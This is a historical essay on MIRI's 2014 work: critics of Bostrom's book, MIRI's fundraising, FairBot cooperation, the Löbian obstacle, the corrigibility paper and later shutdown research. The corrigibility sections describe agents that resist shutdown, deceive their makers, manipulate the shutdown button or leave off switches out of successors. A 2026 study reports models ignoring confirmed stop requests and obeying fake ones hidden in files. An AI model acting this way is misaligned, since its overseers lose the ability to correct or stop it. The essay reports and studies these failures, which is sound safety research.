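Searle's objection seems to miss the book's argument almost completely, and Bostrom had already answered it in a footnote that MIRI quoted. He says there that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He believed, against Searle, that it could, but he didn't think his argument depended on it. Russell explained why in a reply to several sceptics. If a machine chooses values for many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others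 to extremes to improve the result even slightly, and one of those may be something people care about. The machine needn't be conscious or hate anybody for this to happen.

Searle also gave the impression that Bostrom thought the danger was close, but Bostrom was less confident of early success than many AI researchers. In a 2013 survey of the field's most cited authors, the median estimates were a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to a later arrival, even one after 2100. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another critic, said that nobody knew when human-level AI would come and told everyone to relax. Kaj Sotala, whose study of AI predictions Brooks had cited, pointed out that if nobody knew, Brooks couldn't be confident that it was far away.

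When Bostrom took questions from the public on Reddit, one reader asked whether he was like a bear imagining a "superbear" with bigger claws, unable to conceive of a human being. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA Series*, agreed that people's ideas about superintelligence were quite possibly "very naive", and concluded that its designers should avoid building today's misconceptions into it permanently. He also said it would be bad news if superintelligence turned out to be physically impossible.

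General accounts of the subject from 2025 and 2026 still treat *Superintelligence* as the book that did most to spread concern about extinction from AI. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a much blunter book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also became a bestseller.

### Three ways to raise money

MIRI's first fundraiser of 2014 was SV Gives, a 24-hour drive for Silicon Valley charities on 6 May, before Superintelligence came out. Every hour, the organisers gave $2,000 to the charity that had the most individual donors that hour. The minimum gift was $10, and people could give again each hour. MIRI therefore asked its supporters to give $10 every hour they were awake. It most wanted donations between 1 and 7 a.m. California time, when other charities' donors would be asleep but MIRI's supporters abroad would be awake.

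The plan worked. According to the LessWrong post *MIRI donation collaboration station redux the final push*, MIRI won 21 of the 24 hourly prizes, worth $42,000. One supporter reported that the organisers had accidentally limited each charity to one prize, and that MIRI began its long winning streak after pointing out the error. MIRI did not win the grand prize for the most donors over the whole day, $250,000 worth of hardware, software and consulting from Microsoft.

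On the day, MIRI (2014) counted $110,245 in donations. It also competed with other organisations for hourly prizes. Prizes and matching funds added about $63,000, and MIRI later put the total at about $175,000. The event brought in most of the year's new donors, though they generally gave small amounts. In June MIRI called the event a big success "for many organizations, and especially for MIRI".

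The summer challenge was simpler. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and two other donors, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall, offered to match every donation dollar for dollar, up to $200,000. MIRI counted gifts matched by employers and up to six months of promised monthly donations. It reached the limit on 15 August, the last day, with 116 donors giving an average of about $1,700. More than 3,000 accounts also sent MIRI stellars, which MIRI left out of the total because their value was so unstable (*2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!*, 2014).

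The winter challenge ran from the start of December to 10 January on the same principle, but Peter Thiel's foundation matched donations only up to $100,000. MIRI said it had set a smaller target than the year before partly because it had already done much more fundraising before December. Muehlhauser (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter* that the challenge had succeeded. Its 83 donors gave an average of about $1,200.

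| Source | Amount | Share of 2014 donations | Prizes or matching funds included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV Gives | about $175,000 | 14% | about $63,000 |
| Summer challenge | about $400,000 | 32% | $200,000 |
| Winter challenge | about $200,000 | 16% | $100,000 |
| Thiel Foundation, separate gift | about $150,000 | 12% | none |
| Jed McCaleb | about $105,000 | 8% | none |
| All other donations | about $208,000 | 17% | not stated |

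Thiel's foundation, Tallinn, Evans, Schwall and McCaleb together gave about $555,000, or 45 percent of the year's donations. MIRI had many small supporters, but it couldn't have paid for its new researchers without a few large ones.

### Why the total fell

MIRI raised less in 2014 than in 2013, and attributed the difference to a single 2013 gift of about $525,000 from McCaleb, the cryptocurrency developer who later launched Stellar. His 2014 gift was about $420,000 smaller.

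MIRI's description of the change is not quite consistent. It says that the 2014 total was "slightly less" than the 2013 total, and that donations grew "slightly" if one leaves out McCaleb's gifts in both years. If other donations grew only slightly, the total must have fallen by something like a quarter, whereas a slight fall in the total would mean that other donations grew a lot. McCaleb's gift explains the fall in either case, but donors could have formed quite different ideas of how MIRI was doing.

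The total also fell far short of MIRI's own goal, which Muehlhauser called very ambitious. Soon after setting it, MIRI decided to concentrate on recruiting instead, and he still thought this was the right choice. It's hard to judge whether it was, because a shortage of staff had slowed the recruiting too, and more money might have helped with that.

### Did matching bring in new money?

In the December issue, Muehlhauser urged readers to "Donate now to double your impact". Donating would double a reader's impact only if the large donor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on something less useful.

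Karnofsky, MIRI's critic from the strategy conversation, had attacked such appeals in 2011 in GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*. He thought most matching was illusory, because the large donor had usually decided to give anyway. Some donors planning six-figure gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities would almost certainly have let GiveWell present those gifts as matching funds, but he said that would have felt dishonest. He accepted that some matches were real, since a funder might give only if a charity raised enough for a specific project, or might make a gift conditional to influence other donors. But he worried that donors who responded to such pressure would encourage more funders to use it.

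Some of his readers disagreed. Vipul Naik argued that a matching donor pays for any influence with real money, and that small donors benefit from the large donor's research. Another reader, who regularly set up matching challenges, said he gave more than he had planned when they succeeded. Guy Srinivasan had supplied part of the matching money for one of the Singularity Institute's drives and declared that any unmatched money would go to "partying". This would make the match real, but Karnofsky said it sounded like extortion.

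GiveWell later changed its practice. In a trial in late 2019, four donors put up $250,000 in matching funds, and 740 new donors gave enough to use all of it. In 2020 GiveWell decided to run matching campaigns regularly, but only with money it believed the matching donors wouldn't otherwise have given. It would return any matching funds that went unused. Karnofsky's objection to illusory matching still applied, but GiveWell now thought a charity could avoid the problem with some effort.

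SV Gives is the MIRI fundraiser most likely to have brought in new money. MIRI had to win the $63,000 in a competition with other charities, and the money came from people who didn't normally support MIRI. But most of it would otherwise have gone to those charities, so the gain to the world depends on whether MIRI used it better than they would have.

In a note to the appeal for its winter challenge, MIRI explained that Thiel had promised $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 only if other donors matched it. So at most 40 percent of his money depended on other donors. MIRI deserves credit for telling donors this, and for leaving the unconditional part out of the match. Nobody can know whether Thiel would have withheld the other $100,000, because MIRI raised enough to reach the matching limit.

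MIRI gave no such explanation in its summer appeal. Tallinn, Evans and Schwall may have meant their condition seriously, or they may have intended to give $200,000 regardless. A sceptical donor should have assumed that a gift to the summer challenge was worth only its face value. Even when such a condition is genuine, one person's gift releases extra money only if others wouldn't have filled the gap.

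*The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* recommends trusting a match only if the funder would match gifts to any charity, a stricter test that neither of MIRI's challenges would pass. A challenge can still be useful if people give sooner, or give at all, because of the deadline. MIRI also had a practical reason to want many small donors. Under American tax law, a public charity is expected to get part of its support from the general public, and any one donor's giving above 2 percent of the charity's total support doesn't count toward that part.

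## April to December: the technical reports and the draft research agenda

MIRI's donors were paying mainly for mathematics, but a new paper usually got only one line in the newsletter. MIRI counted 14 technical papers and reports in 2014 and 10 in 2013, though seven of the 2013 ones were very short reports from the December workshop. The 2014 total is slightly inflated because it includes the research agenda itself and a series of blog posts by Bensinger. Three of the 14 dealt with how an agent should make decisions, three with agents that build their own successors, and two with assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The others included a paper on how an AI could learn concepts and one on how it could accept being switched off.

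### Cooperation by proof

Each player in the prisoner's dilemma gains by betrayal, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) considered players that are computer programs and can read each other's code before choosing. All six authors attended the May workshop.

Earlier researchers had designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it betrays even a copy with one extra comment. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent were also simulating it, neither would ever finish. The six authors studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and betrays otherwise.

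Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots don't get stuck waiting for proofs about each other. Take a formal system S that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "S has a proof of P". According to the theorem, if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. This is surprising because □P → P means only that P is true if S can prove it, yet S can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway.

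Now let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first".

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so □A → B and □B → A.
2. If S can prove both A and B, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" together can prove each separately: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
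5. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B".

Both programs find this proof if they search long enough, so they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, who visited MIRI in 2014, was the first to prove this. The two FairBots needn't be copies of each other, and can even be written in different programming languages. As long as arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods, no opponent can exploit them.

FairBot's main flaw, according to the paper, is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which it could safely betray. The paper therefore introduces PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but betrays the program that always cooperates. The paper also describes several obstacles to defining a sense in which one such program could be the best possible.

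These programs would need far too much computing time to be practical. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the result for programs with limited resources, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The FairBot argument appears again in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). The result is elegant, but it helps only players who can read each other's code and reason about it reliably.

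### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem was much less helpful for tiling agents. MIRI thought people might build a moderately intelligent AI that then improved itself or built something smarter, so the outcome would depend on the first AI's judgement of its successor. The first AI would have to trust the successor's reasoning in general, because if it could work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be any smarter.

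Suppose the first agent acts only when it can prove in S that an action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Before switching the successor on, it tries to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. Since the successor will act only on a proof, the first agent needs only to show that if S proves an action is safe, then the action is safe. But this is □P → P again, which S can prove only for actions it can already prove safe. The first agent would have to check each action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. This is the Löbian obstacle that Yudkowsky had discussed with Steinhardt.

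One way out is to give the first agent a stronger system, with an extra axiom saying that S is trustworthy. Then it can approve a successor that uses S. But the successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, and eventually the agents run out of axioms. An agent could start with enough axioms for a million generations. A reviewer suggested something like this, and Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that it helped in a sense but didn't address the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning couldn't handle self-trust, and wasn't planning to run such an agent.

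The reports of 2014 tried several approaches. In August, at a conference in Quebec City, Fallenstein and Soares presented a paper on self-improving agents that are part of the world they reason about. Yudkowsky replaced proof with probability, and looked for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected value at each step would choose a successor that does the same. Soares later adapted the work to causal graphs, diagrams of what influences what. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), claimed only partial solutions. Many of the same obstacles reappeared in early attempts to combine probability with logic.

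### The shutdown button

On 18 October MIRI (2014) released a paper by Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares and Armstrong on what it called "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The published version, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), defines a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Like Bostrom, Soares and his colleagues thought almost any goal would give an advanced agent a reason to resist correction.

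The paper argues against solving this by penalising deception, because the agent would still have a reason to deceive people and would search for methods the penalty didn't cover. It compares such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

They studied a simple model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score on a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The programmers have one function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine them so that the agent:

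- shuts down if someone presses the button
- has no incentive to prevent this
- has no incentive to cause it
- builds other agents only if they obey the button too
- otherwise does its normal work

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. But if shutdown scores too low, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it scores too high, the agent has a reason to press the button itself or behave so badly that somebody else does.

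Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adds a correction that makes the two cases equally good. If *a* is the agent's first action and E means the expected value, then:

Button not pressed: U = U_N

Button pressed: U = U_S + f(a)

f(a) = E[U_N, if not pressed] − E[U_S, if pressed]

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. The correction adds 8 in the second case, so the agent expects 10 either way and won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. It will still shut down when told to, because it gets the extra 8 whatever it does after the press.

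However, the agent doesn't care whether its successors obey the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Adding an off switch would take a little work and lower the expected value of normal operation from 10 to 9.9. Without the switch, the machinery would keep running after a shutdown, and the expected value of U_S would fall from 2 to −100. But the correction would rise to 110, so the agent would still expect 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Because it prefers 10 to 9.9, it leaves out the switch.

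The correction also gives the agent a reason to control when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and the correction would raise the value with a press to 10 too. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and do something destructive whenever it lost, so that people would shut it down.

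"Corrigibility" suggests that a better way of reasoning about hypothetical situations might fix the coin problem. It is less hopeful about the machinery, because the balancing itself causes that failure. Even with a perfect formula, programmers would still have to define "shut down" for an agent halfway through constructing a building. The paper ends without a solution, but it turned a vague worry into a problem that other people could work on, which MIRI had wanted to do since 2013.

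### The research agenda

In the July newsletter, Muehlhauser mentioned the overview of MIRI's open problems that he had promised. In the October issue, he called it the previous month's major project and said it was "in late draft form" but not ready for release. It came out at the end of the year as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a title MIRI later changed. The October newsletter still called it a "Friendly AI" agenda, whereas the paper calls a superhuman system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

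The longest part is about designing an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all. Soares and Fallenstein divide this into four topics:

- Realistic world-models. The standard theory treats an agent as separate from the world it studies, but a real AI is part of that world and runs on a computer inside it.
- Decision theory. Standard causal reasoning tells a program to betray an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, although the copy is certain to make the same choice.
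- Logical uncertainty. Probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. In practice, someone can know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know what it will do.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. This is the problem of trusting a smarter successor.

The part on error tolerance covers corrigibility and ways to limit an AI's impact on the world. Limited impact is hard to define, because the AI's own memory is a physical object and its behaviour affects its programmers.

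The last part is about specifying values. Soares and Fallenstein repeat Yudkowsky's point that an AI could understand its makers' intentions without adopting them. They hope an AI could learn values from examples, but the examples might mislead it. If it saw many happy people labelled "good", it might build mechanical figures that imitate happiness. It would therefore need to notice what the examples left unclear and ask about it.

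Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they could start on immediately and that few others were studying. This is why the agenda leaves out program verification, which Muehlhauser had discussed with many engineers. They also preferred problems that were especially important for safety and that people couldn't safely leave to a future AI. For example, it would be unwise to rely on an AI with a reason to deceive its makers to design the protection against deception.

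Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to argue for starting work before anyone knew how generally intelligent systems would work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer could finish the search, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for general intelligence. They admitted that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought it would be much riskier not to prepare.

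The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because Shannon knew the exact rules of chess and what counted as winning. Engineers have since built very capable AI without any such theory. The agenda warns that people might create superintelligence with methods they don't understand. That was a good warning, but it also meant that MIRI's mathematics might come too late or fit the wrong kind of machine.

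### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months, so the review covered the agenda but not the 2014 reports. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four written papers. The outside reviewers came from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to discuss it.

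They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda was less promising than other research they might fund. They compared the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. But one paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer.

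Amodei and Steinhardt had already argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, but most of the outside reviewers were unimpressed too. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, was the most optimistic adviser. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's value tentative. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. It wanted more people to work on AI safety, and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others were interested.

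In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and said that two of the papers had led directly to a better result, logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and improves them over time. Soares agreed that practical AI almost certainly wouldn't be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for describing what programs do. He argued that a practical method probably won't work well if it approximates an ideal that doesn't work.

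Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align an AI without understanding its reasoning in a principled way, which is still unsettled. He was also more optimistic than the advisers that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. Their doubts look better justified on this point, because deep learning has dominated the field ever since. Open Philanthropy nevertheless renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, and repeated its reservations in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

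### From mathematics to policy

In May 2016 MIRI announced that it would split its time between the 2014 agenda and a new one on machine learning. In August, MIRI (2016) confirmed the plan, with Jessica Taylor leading the new agenda. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on new research that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this effort had "largely failed".

MIRI then made policy and communication its main work because it was pessimistic about technical research. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it also made the change because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. In a footnote, Lisa Thiergart, who helped with the update, disagreed with the change. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. If governments wouldn't agree to an international halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build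 an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

On its *Research* page, MIRI now calls alignment research "a fairly small part" of its activities, but it still lists the corrigibility paper. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the team behind the 2014 agenda "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That assessment is generous, given what the reviewers thought in 2016, but corrigibility supports it.

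### Corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2014 paper's requirements across a broad class of situations in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward. It proposes separating safety from the task reward and giving safety priority. Soares and colleagues had suspected that a solution might have to abandon maximising a single utility function.

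Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the usual argument shows much about catastrophes. Staying switched on may help with almost any one goal, but an AI could have many goals, including human welfare, and might accept shutdown if its actions would otherwise cause a disaster. He also thinks the proposed solutions make AI systems perform considerably worse. Soares and colleagues had partly answered his first point. An AI that cares about people in some sense may still have the wrong idea of what is good for them. If it were built to maximise their satisfaction, it might decide to drug them, and would then resist anyone who tried to stop it. But Thorstad is right that this example doesn't show how likely such a failure is.

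Researchers can now test real systems too. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven AI models during software tasks with a request to stop, and gave them a way to check that it was genuine. The models usually complied, but none did so in every scenario. Some carried on even after confirming the request, citing unfinished work. Without a way to check, most models ignored genuine requests more often. Some also obeyed fake requests hidden in the files they were reading, so a model that stops for anyone isn't safe either.

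These results are encouraging for the first requirement on the 2014 list, that an agent should stop when told. They provide little evidence about the fourth, because the researchers didn't test whether a model would ensure that other agents it built could also be stopped.
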